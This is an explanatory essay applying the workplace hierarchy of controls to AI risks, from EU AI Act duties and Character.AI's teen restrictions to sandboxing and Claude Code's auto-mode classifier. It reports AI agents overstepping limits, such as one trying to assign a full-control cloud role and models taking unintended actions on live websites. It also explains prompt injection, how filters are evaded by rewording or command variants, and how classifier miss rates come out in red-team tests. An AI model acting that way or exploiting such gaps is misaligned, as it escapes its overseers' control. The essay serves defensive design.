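These are the steps of "design, guard and warn", but the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to take them in order, while Article 9(5) only lists what providers must ensure. The second item follows the first because it covers the risks that remain after design, but the required information is due in every case. The first item also gives elimination no priority over reduction, so a provider that reduces a risk by design does not have to show that removing it was impossible. In the United States, the word "feasible" led to years of argument over respirators. It may do so again, although "technically feasible" seems to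 leave less room for arguments about cost.

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. If a deployer has too few staff to check the system's output, for example, much of the resulting risk is probably outside the provider's duty.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law came into force six days before the original start date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical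 standards. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and have so far published one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have little agreed guidance on what "adequate design" requires.

### One assistant at five levels

Suppose a small firm has an AI assistant that reads email, sends messages and pays invoices. It would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but it could lose the firm a lot of money. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send the assistant text, including a hidden instruction to pay a new account. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's email as the same kind of input, and may follow either. The table gives one control against fraudulent payments for each level of the hierarchy.

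| Level | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The assistant has no access to the bank account, and a bookkeeper pays the invoices | The fraudster deceives the bookkeeper instead |
| Substitution | Ordinary software with fixed rules pays only invoices that match a purchase order | A forged invoice matches a real order |
| Engineering control | The bank accepts payments from the assistant only to approved suppliers and up to a daily limit, and the assistant cannot change either | Somebody sets the limit too high or approves a false supplier |
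| Administrative control | A staff member approves every payment | The staff member approves without reading |
| PPE | Staff run a scanning tool on suspicious emails before letting the assistant handle them | Nobody runs the tool, or it misses the trick |

These controls cover only payments. Even without access to the bank, the assistant could send the firm's contracts to a stranger, so its messages need separate controls.

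*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent only the tools its role requires and having a person approve financial transactions. It groups both as architecture-level controls. The hierarchy of controls separates them, because an agent cannot use a tool it doesn't have, while approval requires a person's attention every time.

An instruction to the assistant, such as "never pay a new supplier", is harder to place in the hierarchy. It resembles an administrative control, except that the model, rather than a worker, has to follow the rule. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls necessary but insufficient, similarly resembles staff training. Both belong below a limit that the bank enforces because they work only when the model complies, even though developers may describe them as technical safeguards.

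### What could count as protective equipment

Wayne found PPE the hardest level to translate, because anything between a person and a program is also software and so looks like an engineering control. PPE fits better in computer security, where people may be the victims. Wayne's examples are secure browsers, password managers and two-factor authentication.

A tool that detects faked voices would be protective equipment if an employee had to run it on a suspicious call. The same tool would be an engineering control if the firm built it into its phone system to check every call, because nobody would have to decide to use it, though it would be no more accurate.

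Equipment is even harder to imagine for psychosocial hazards. In a version of the hierarchy that covers psychological hazards, WorkSafe Saskatchewan (2026) pairs PPE with opportunities for workers to build resilience. Resilience courses for workers who get their tasks from a chatbot would then rank at the bottom, which seems right because the courses don't change the chatbot's demands. Schwab, a software engineer who recommends the hierarchy to programming teams, counts automated monitoring as partly PPE and partly an administrative control, since somebody has to respond to the alarm and contain the damage.

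### Where the analogy is weakest

An AI system's hazardous ability is often what makes it useful. A used needle has no further use, but a firm may have bought its assistant for its access to the bank account. Of the 35 developers of AI agents in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), eight had limited which tools their agents could access or how the agents used them, and five had scaled back what they expected the agents to do. These controls narrowed what the agents could do, made them less flexible or required more human oversight. The drug block in Philadelphia had the same kind of drawback.

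Agents often have more access than they need. An agent that pays a firm's 40 suppliers does not need to be able to pay anyone else. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that strict limits suit agents better than employees. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them, while a firm can run a separate copy of an agent for each job. One copy could read email but not make payments, and another could make payments but see only a supplier number and an amount. Some risk would remain, because the first copy could still pass a false amount to the second.

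The person harmed may not be the user. Dobbe recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many went into debt or lost their homes. Training might have made the officials more careful, but no warning or protective tool for users would have reached the families. This is a reason to start at the top of the hierarchy, since controls at the source also protect bystanders. Dobbe also thinks the families needed proper ways to contest the decision, but the hierarchy has no level for putting things right afterwards. Wayne notices the same gap with database backups.

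Attackers adapt to controls, which a hazard such as acid cannot do. The injury studies behind the hierarchy mostly measured accidents, so they show little about how well controls work against someone trying to get around them. Adaptation probably strengthens the case for removing abilities from an AI agent. A fraudster can reword an email until it gets past a filter, but rewording it won't get a payment through if the bank refuses to make it. The limit has to be outside the agent, however. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that an agent able to write code could, in principle, write code that bypasses its own guardrails.

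Many AI safeguards are themselves learned models, which don't work every time. Dobbe points out that training a system towards an objective can make unsafe output less likely but never rule it out. If a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and 500 arrive in a year, about five will get through. No one has to decide to use the filter, but it is no more reliable than an operator who remembers to wear goggles 99 times in 100. A control therefore shouldn't rank high in the hierarchy just because it is built in. A firm also has to ask how often the control fails and whether an attacker can choose when it does.

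Finally, most deployers buy their AI and cannot redesign it. Sadowski distinguishes between employers and developers. An employer can train staff to work near a self-driving forklift and tell them how management will use the camera footage, but usually only the vendor's developers can make the software explain the forklift's behaviour. Deployers also have little control over the data and model levels that Ziosi and colleagues describe. They still have the strongest control, because they decide whether to use the system for a task. They also usually decide which accounts and files it can open.

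Employers may be legally responsible for hazards from AI systems they didn't design. In 2026 New South Wales passed Australia's first express safety duty for digital work systems, which covers software that allocates work or monitors staff. The duty will begin on a date still to be proclaimed, according to Holding Redlich's *NSW Government Bulletin*. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, employers are responsible for impossible workloads set by an algorithm, whether they designed the software or bought it. Employers therefore have a strong reason to ask vendors for the controls they cannot build themselves.

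### Ranking controls and stacking them

AI safety researchers more often borrow a different idea from engineering, defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one catches what another misses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopts this approach for its research agenda. An essay on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI company Anthropic proposes "many largely-independent lines of defense" to catch a model whose goals have gone wrong.

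Lists of AI safeguards also tend not to show which kind to try first. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and sorted them into governance, technical, operational and transparency measures. These categories help people find measures and compare terms, but they don't show which measures are stronger. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) grades its controls for AI agents by how mandatory they are, not by how strong they are. According to the paper, significant risk is likely to remain even after several controls are applied.

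Schwab does not object to using several layers of controls, but thinks that teams who use them without ranking them look for ways to make a failure less likely and overlook ways to make it impossible, such as deleting sensitive data they no longer need. These teams also come to value the number of controls over their strength, so that a training session and a code change each count as one layer.

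The combined miss rate of stacked filters can also be misleading. Suppose the firm puts three filters in front of its assistant, and each misses one malicious email in ten. If their misses are independent, only one email in 1,000 gets past all three, but a fraudster who sends 1,000 different emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the filters tend to miss the same emails, which is likely when they use similar models, up to one in ten could get through. With the bank's list of approved suppliers in place, an email that gets past every filter still cannot cause a payment to an unlisted account, as long as the list is correct.

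*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering an agent's actions as it runs usually cannot make the agent safe if it has broad access to tools and a poorly defined job. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that routine operation can gradually make layered safeguards less well calibrated and less independent of each other. Every layer is also one more thing that can break. Wayne cites a talk on Netflix outages, many of which came from software meant to protect the system.

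Stacking controls makes most sense where nobody knows how to remove the hazard. Anthropic's essay is about a model whose goals may be wrong without its developers knowing. For that hazard, the top of the hierarchy offers few options other than not deploying the model. The office assistant is an easier case because the firm can immediately decide which accounts the assistant may pay, then add filters and approvals for the remaining risk.

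## Elimination and substitution: removing the AI hazard or replacing it

Taking away an AI office assistant's access to a firm's bank account counts as elimination, even if the firm keeps using the assistant. A company can eliminate an AI hazard at four scales. It can decide not to deploy a system, withhold one tool or permission from it, keep a capability out of the model, or bar one group of people from one use.

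One way to test whether a measure eliminates a hazard is to suppose that every filter, instruction and human check fails at once. If the harm could then happen, the hazard is still there and other controls are preventing the harm.

### From a whole system to one group of users

Sometimes the law rules out deployment. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has, since February 2025, prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore cannot use software to judge from call-centre workers' voices whether they are friendly enough. Without the software, nobody has to review its scores or train staff to cope with its mistakes. The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so companies may still use systems that detect drowsy drivers. It classes software that reads customers' moods as high-risk rather than prohibiting it.

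Withholding a permission is less disruptive because the rest of the system keeps working. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. This eliminates the hazard only if the agent cannot achieve the same result another way. An agent without an email tool may still be able to send messages through a webmail page in its browser, so a firm has to check what the remaining tools can do together.

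Keeping a capability out of a model matters most when the developer will lose control of the model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 for anyone to download and alter. Once people have their own copies, OpenAI cannot withhold permissions or close accounts, so it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data.

Closing a use to one group leaves the system unchanged for everybody else. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, did this in November 2025 when it ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Of the four measures, this one fits the definition of elimination least well, because it removes the hazard only for users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and minors it fails to identify can still use open-ended chat.

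### Why a refusal does not count

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. A model trained to refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen still has the knowledge and is only less likely to share it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing safeguards of this kind have struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further to restore the harmful behaviour. Each step is one small update to the model. Unlearning is similarly vulnerable to this fine-tuning.

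Filtering the training data comes closer to elimination. Software discards documents on the dangerous subject before training begins, so the model never learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, more than ten times better than earlier methods. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

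Other results are less dramatic. Chen, Tucker, Panickssery and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. On a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model was weak, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much filtering would reduce a much more capable model's harmful knowledge.

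There is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and filtered out individual tokens as well as whole documents. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But even the largest models were small by current standards.

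Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information it gets later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model retrieved it with a search tool. Connecting a filtered model to the open web may therefore undo part of the filtering's benefit.

Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on different proportions of toxic text. The models trained on more of it were easier to steer away from toxic output afterwards, with less damage to their general abilities. This is probably because a model needs some exposure to toxic language to represent it distinctly enough for a later method to suppress it. Filtering also works poorly for skills that have legitimate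 uses. Attackers and defenders look for the same bugs in the same code, and a model trained without that knowledge would be a poor programmer.

A developer also has to know in advance what to leave out, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A filter also affects every user. A vaccine researcher who needs the missing biology can't get it by proving who they are unless the developer keeps a second, unfiltered model, which brings the hazard back wherever that model runs.

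### Replacing the system with something simpler

Substitution broadly means replacing an AI system with ordinary software that follows fixed rules, a narrower model, or a system that gives advice but cannot act on it. A shop could replace a general chatbot with a search box, or with a model that picks only from answers the staff have written. It could also limit the chatbot to drafting refunds for an employee to send. This last option stops the chatbot from paying out money itself, but it depends on people more than the other two do.

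Sadowski gives the example of a smart ventilation system in a factory that uses cameras and machine vision to detect when somebody enters a restricted area, then increases the ventilation or shuts off hazardous machinery. Sadowski suggests asking whether a laser curtain (a row of light beams across the entrance) or a door with a switch might be safer, though each device can fail in different ways.

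| Device | What it detects | How it could miss a person | What could set it off needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with machine vision | Shapes it has learned to recognise as people | The worker looks unlike the people in the training data, or stands behind a pillar | An object that resembles a person |
| Laser curtain | Anything that breaks a beam | The worker comes in another way | A trolley |
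| Door switch | The door opening | Somebody has propped the door open | Somebody looks in and leaves |

The simpler devices can fail too, but their failures are easier to predict. An inspector can test the laser curtain by walking through it to see whether the machine stops. The result will hold for other workers regardless of their appearance, whereas a successful test of the camera with one worker does not show that it will recognise another. The laser curtain also records no images, so workers don't have to wonder how management might use them.

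The camera's one advantage is that it can show whether anyone is still in the room. A laser curtain at the entrance detects only a crossing, and a door switch detects only that the door has opened. The camera may be worth its drawbacks if the ventilation has to match the number of people present, but it probably isn't if the aim is to stop a machine when somebody comes in. Sadowski recommends removing a trained algorithm where it is unnecessary or performs no better than fixed software or a person, and suspects that some companies install one for its "cool factor".

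Sadowski classifies this example as elimination because the trained algorithm is removed. It could equally be substitution, since another device now detects people. If the hazard is the machine behind the door, then the camera, the curtain and the switch are all engineering controls, and the factory has only replaced one with another. The label matters less than the fact that the machine is still there. Managers who are satisfied that they have eliminated the AI may forget to ask whether anyone needs to enter the area while the machine is running.

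### When the replacement brings its own hazard

Safety professionals call it regrettable substitution when a replacement turns out to have its own hazard, as carbon tetrachloride did. More recently, many manufacturers that used bisphenol A in plastics and till receipts switched to a related chemical, bisphenol S, after research linked bisphenol A to hormonal effects. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed the laboratory and animal studies and concluded that bisphenol S and another substitute, bisphenol F, were as hormonally active as bisphenol A. This mistake is easy to make because a chemical that can replace another often has a similar structure, and so may share its hazards.

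In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association closed its helpline, partly out of concern about liability when volunteers handled people in crisis, and directed people to a chatbot called Tessa. Tessa was supposed to be safe because experts had written its answers. But the company that ran it had added generative AI, and the association took it offline after a user reported that it had recommended losing weight. A deployer who chooses a narrow system for safety therefore has to make sure that the vendor doesn't later add capabilities to it.

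A newer replacement may also prove regrettable. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a restricted version of its chatbot for people aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users to it if they state an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. Less than two months later the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the teen version, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. If the ordinary version has the same failures, the old hazard remains and the substitution is incomplete rather than regrettable. The substitution could also create a new hazard, since parents may supervise a chatbot less when its maker presents it as built for teenagers.

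### What Character.AI removed

Character.AI combined elimination with substitution. A 2024 lawsuit, recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn a 14-year-old boy into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. More lawsuits followed. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first and less as the date approached, according to Fortune (2025).

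The hazard here was the conversation itself, not particular facts in the training data. A character that remembers what a teenager said yesterday, answers at any hour and never ends the exchange can become the centre of that teenager's life. Reminders that the character is not human leave the conversation in place. Ending open-ended chat for teenagers went further, but adults kept their chats and the characters stayed on the platform.

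Minors could still generate images within safety limits and read their old conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. To replace chat, the company offered Stories, in which a user picks characters, a genre and a premise, then steers the plot through a series of choices. Stories is plausibly less hazardous than chat, because the user directs fiction instead of confiding in a companion. But it keeps the same characters, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether teenagers become attached to them in this form too.

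### How the company checked ages

How well the restriction works depends on how well the company can identify users under 18. Character.AI said it would combine its own age model with outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The model estimates age from how people use the service, including the type of character they choose to chat with, according to EMARKETER, and their chats and connected accounts, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*.

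Any such model will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults, and the numbers can be large. According to court papers summarised by Bot Mutiny, there were more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. A model that caught 90% of those minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would miss about 210,000 minors and cut off about 975,000 adults. Those adults would need a way to prove their age, such as showing an identity document, which creates another hazard. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor held to review age appeals.

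Accounts of the age checks conflict. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, tells parents that there is no age verification and that users can easily enter a false date of birth. Its undated guide also describes the company as still working on the ban, so it probably predates the new system. Doubts about that system have persisted. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned checks the day after the announcement, though child safety advocates praised the decision. A year later, a coalition of state attorneys general told a court that minors could get around the restriction and that it applied only to those the company correctly identified.

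### What is known of the effects

Character.AI's restriction took effect on schedule, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists it as in force from 25 November 2025. It is not known whether the restriction protected anyone, because no published study compares how teenagers fared before and after it or counts how many stopped using chatbots altogether. Futurism noted that the company's announcement cited no internal safety research. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company gave internal risk scores to users it flagged, so some of the data that could help probably exist.

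The removal may itself have endangered some users. Shortly before it took effect, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that children might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* also reports the case of a boy who became despondent after his mother took away his phone to punish him. After his death, she came to see this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One case can't show how common such a reaction is, but it is a good reason not to end access overnight. Character.AI consulted experts in teen online safety, reduced users' daily hours before the removal, and gave them lists of other teen forums and mental health resources.

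### What has changed since

Early in 2026 the company added lower-level controls, including help for users who mention suicide and closer monitoring of conversations, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The filings do not show that removing teenagers' chats caused the bankruptcy. According to the filings, the company was unsustainable even without its legal problems, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

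The bankruptcy exposed a weakness in Character.AI's restriction. Two days after the filing, the attorneys general pointed out that the restriction was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it at any time. A hospital that throws out its old needles would have to buy new ones to bring the hazard back, but Character.AI's new owner could do so by changing a setting. The attorneys general also objected that the restriction did not cover Stories. They wanted any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to check ages with more than a self-reported date of birth.

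In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI together with its users' private chats, including those from accounts registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The company has since met part of that objection by excluding the accounts and data of under-18 users from the sale, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform at over $32 million. The court has yet to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

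The attorneys general think the company probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data between 2022 and 2025, when it lacked adequate age checks. Unless somebody corrects those records before the sale, the chats of a 15-year-old who once claimed to be 20 will probably go to the buyer with the adults' chats. The company says that the buyer is committed to its high safety and privacy standards, but that commitment is much looser than a court order that specifically forbids open-ended chat with minors.

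### Lost benefits and less safe alternatives

Removing a use of AI also removes whatever good it did. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, because blanket bans cut children off from beneficial tools. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. However, they studied adults over short periods, so their result does not show that a lonely 14-year-old is better off after a year of nightly chats. Feeling less lonely with a chatbot could also be part of how dependence begins.

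This loss affects some teenagers more than others. A teenager who used Character.AI to write adventure stories can do much the same in Stories. A teenager who talked to a character because there was nobody else to talk to loses more, and is also more likely to be at risk from the chats. A sensible replacement for that teenager would include contact with people, which Stories does not provide.

Teenagers may also move to a service with fewer safeguards. No one seems to have counted how many left Character.AI for one, but age checks on pornography sites offer a comparison. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) studied US states that began to require these checks. Searches fell by 51% for the largest site that complied and rose by 48% for the largest that didn't. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The figures cover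 people of all ages, so many of those who switched may have been adults who didn't want to show identification.

If teenagers behave similarly, removing the chats at one company protects fewer of them than its own usage figures would suggest. Rules that bind every large provider would leave teenagers fewer alternatives, though a provider abroad might ignore them. An appealing substitute may help more, because teenagers who like it have less reason to look for the original elsewhere. The quality of features such as Stories therefore matters for safety as well as for business. If the feature is too dull, teenagers will leave for an unrestricted chatbot, but if it is too much like the old chats, it may bring back the attachment the company meant to prevent.

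## Engineering controls: barriers, limits and automatic checks

A firm that wants its AI assistant to pay invoices can't remove that ability, and it may not find simpler software that does the job as well. The next level of the hierarchy is engineering controls. Most engineering controls for AI can be identified by whether they still work when the user does nothing. For example, a bank's daily limit on the assistant's payments works even when nobody at the firm is watching, whereas a rule that staff must check each payment works only if they follow it.

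The question is about the moment of use. Someone still has to set the limit and review it when the business grows, but only occasionally, just as a factory's ventilation needs occasional servicing.

### Settings, alarms and delays

An optional safety setting counts as an engineering control only if it is on by default. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had to select auto mode, an automatic check on risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode since 14 August, although users can still switch it off. This change alone made auto mode an engineering control for people who never open the settings.

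A driver-monitoring camera that only sounds an alarm is harder to classify, because it watches the driver's eyes automatically but protects only drivers who react to the alarm. It works as a warning. If the car also slows down and stops when the driver doesn't respond, the camera becomes part of an engineering control.

AI monitoring has the same weakness, so the important design choice is what happens when nobody answers an alert. OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to pause a model automatically if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). An agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour, but the pause doesn't require anyone to respond.

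Some measures work as engineering controls for one hazard but not for another. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) suggested adding delays between requests to a code-writing model to discourage abnormal use and encourage people to review its output. The delay limits the number of requests whatever the user does, but it improves review only if the user spends the time reading the code.

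Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also qualifies as an engineering control, and Ziosi and colleagues classify such measures that way. But refusal training works only when the model behaves as trained, so the term better fits controls outside the model.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. The operator sets up a separate system, often a simulated computer, copies in only the files the agent needs, and blocks every network connection the task doesn't require. When the agent finishes, the operator takes out the results. If the agent deletes everything it can find, the firm still has the originals. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code distinguishes sandboxing, which limits what an action can affect once it runs, from permission settings, which determine whether the agent asks before it acts.

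Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out the drawbacks of isolation. Each new ability needs its own configuration, which adds maintenance, and any task that requires the internet or the user's main computer breaks the isolation.

Even when an agent runs outside a sandbox, a firm can limit its access to what the task requires. An agent that reports on monthly spending needs to read the billing records but not change them. In one case at Anthropic, Claude was setting up read-only access to billing and tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mistake, but if the agent's own account had lacked permission to assign that role, the attempt would have failed without auto mode.

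Another control separates reading untrusted text from taking action. For example, one copy of the office assistant reads email and another makes payments. This works best if the first copy can pass on only a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software rejects any form that contains anything else. That check keeps hidden instructions out of a number field but would still let a false amount through, so the firm also needs a limit on payments.

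The same principle applies to auto mode's own settings. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the automatic check ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder. Developers often download projects written by strangers, and such a project could otherwise include a rule that loosens the check on the agent working on it.

Caps on spending or speed limit the total harm from the harmful actions that will get through. If the assistant can pay out at most $500 a day and the bookkeeper reviews the account every seven days, a fraud can cost no more than $3,500 before the bookkeeper has a chance to notice it. Without the cap, the first false invoice could empty the account.

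A cap has to be high enough for ordinary work. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended measuring normal use first, so that unusual volumes stand out. They also thought developers should rely heavily on limits on the number of requests until confident that they had dealt with a new model's hazards, even though this would hold back some harmless applications.

### Answering before the AI does

Software can also enforce the order in which people do things. A program for diagnosing skin conditions could show a doctor the photograph, require a diagnosis, save it, and only then reveal the AI's answer. That way, the doctor doesn't have to remember to make an independent diagnosis first.

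Some evidence supports this order. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in Nature Medicine in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion deferred to it more. Even physicians did this, particularly when the recommendation came with an explanation written by a language model.

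Deferring more to the AI does harm only when the AI is wrong. Among members of the public, the AI's explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those effects add up, the explanations help these users overall as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Making people answer first probably helps most when they know something the AI doesn't, as an experienced doctor might, and may do little for a patient who has no idea what a rash could be.

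The program can require doctors to enter a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, but it can't ensure that they think carefully about it. A doctor with a full waiting room may type the first diagnosis that comes to mind and change it as soon as the AI's answer appears. The extra step also takes time, even in easy cases, so it makes most sense where a wrong diagnosis would be serious.

### How auto mode decides

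Automatic review puts a second AI model between an agent and its actions. Claude Code runs commands on a developer's computer, so a mistake can delete files or expose passwords. In auto mode, it handles each proposed action as follows:

1. Fixed rules come first. If the user or the organisation has forbidden an action, Claude Code blocks it, and no later step can reverse this. A fixed rule can also require a person's approval.
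2. Low-risk actions go ahead without review. These include searching files and editing those inside the project, where the developer can undo a change. Auto mode also respects narrow permissions that the user has already granted, but suspends any that would let the agent run whatever program it likes.
3. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, examines nearly everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.
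4. The classifier refuses some actions whatever the user wants. It blocks other dangerous actions unless a listed exception applies or the user has asked for exactly that action. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a specific request to overwrite it does.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running with no user to ask, the session ends.

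Auto mode always blocks some actions, mainly sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Claude Code also blocks an action when the check produces no answer, for instance because the connection failed. This default is sensible because an attacker could otherwise get an action through by breaking the check.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. It also removes the files and web pages that the agent has read, so that hidden instructions in them can't influence the decision. This leaves the classifier with less context. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the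 job's number or made it up.

### How much it misses

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
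| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

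Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode by inserting simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks it had not shared. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had seen and worked on, which could make the classifier look better than it is. On the attacks that Apollo withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. If the old version also missed 12% of these attacks, the new version would miss about 7.8%, so the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks.

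Readers can learn little from a miss rate without a description of the dangerous actions tested. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate does not apply to everyday work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. In a different test comparing auto mode with 1,053 human testers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test shows little about how much auto mode's classifier helps. The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are a clearer test of automatic review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with its own automatic review switched on.

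### Seventy in a thousand, or none

Auto mode's classifier is a probabilistic filter, so it misclassifies some actions. A structural barrier makes an action impossible however it is classified. If an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions, a filter that misses 7% lets 70 through. If the agent has no permission to perform those actions, none get through, as long as its permissions are configured correctly.

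A misconfigured barrier can let through all 1,000 dangerous actions. If two in every 100 firms misconfigure it, the barrier lets through an average of 20 in 1,000 across all firms. That is fewer than the filter lets through, but all of them happen at the firms that made the mistake. The filter is most useful as a backup for these mistakes. Using both controls would reduce the average to 1.4, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons.

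Auto mode's ban on sending data outside has no exceptions, but it is still a filter because it works only if the classifier detects a leak. The early version missed 5.7% of simulated leaks. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic advises organisations to use a fixed rule that applies before the classifier.

Fixed rules can have gaps too. A developer might require approval for every command that begins with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. The rule would not apply to the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push". Closing the network connection to that server would block the transfer however the agent worded the command.

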